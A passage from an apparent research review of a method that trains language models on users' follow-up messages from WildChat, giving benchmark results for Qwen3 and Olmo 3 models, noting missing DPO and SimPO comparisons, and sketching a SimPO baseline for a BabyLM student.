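| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B, after supervised training | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

Most gains were modest, and the largest, for Qwen3-4B, came with a loss on hard prompts. When trained on a random sample of WildChat instead of the selected part, Qwen3-8B gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and lost 0.6 on hard prompts. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged replies lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the follow-ups must have supplied the useful information.

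The method adapted quickly to simulated users with fixed preferences. For a user who wanted short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B's summaries beat the original model's in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions, and in more than 95% after 200. But Qwen3-8B both simulated this user and judged the summaries.

Kleine Buening and colleagues compared their method with the model before training, with a model trained to imitate the logs, and, for personal tastes, with a model given the user's preferences in its prompt. They did not compare it with DPO, SimPO or any other preference loss. The Olmo model had already been trained with DPO, so its results show only that the method can add something after DPO. They argue that raw conversations contain no explicit preferences and that extracting them requires extra assumptions.

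*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) uses a user's follow-up messages to guide rewrites of the model's earlier replies, then trains the model with DPO. These rewrites worked better than rewrites made without that guidance.

A SimPO baseline for follow-ups would be easy to build. The student answers a prompt, the user replies, and the student writes a second answer after reading the reply. The second answer becomes the chosen response and the first the rejected one. Self-distillation could train on the same conversations, so the two methods would use the same feedback and differ mainly in how they learn from it. Because the student writes both answers, this baseline would also avoid teaching it another model's style. However, the student would already need to be able to use feedback to improve its answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues found weaker signals in smaller or less instruction-tuned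 models, so a BabyLM student would probably still need a teacher to write the correction.
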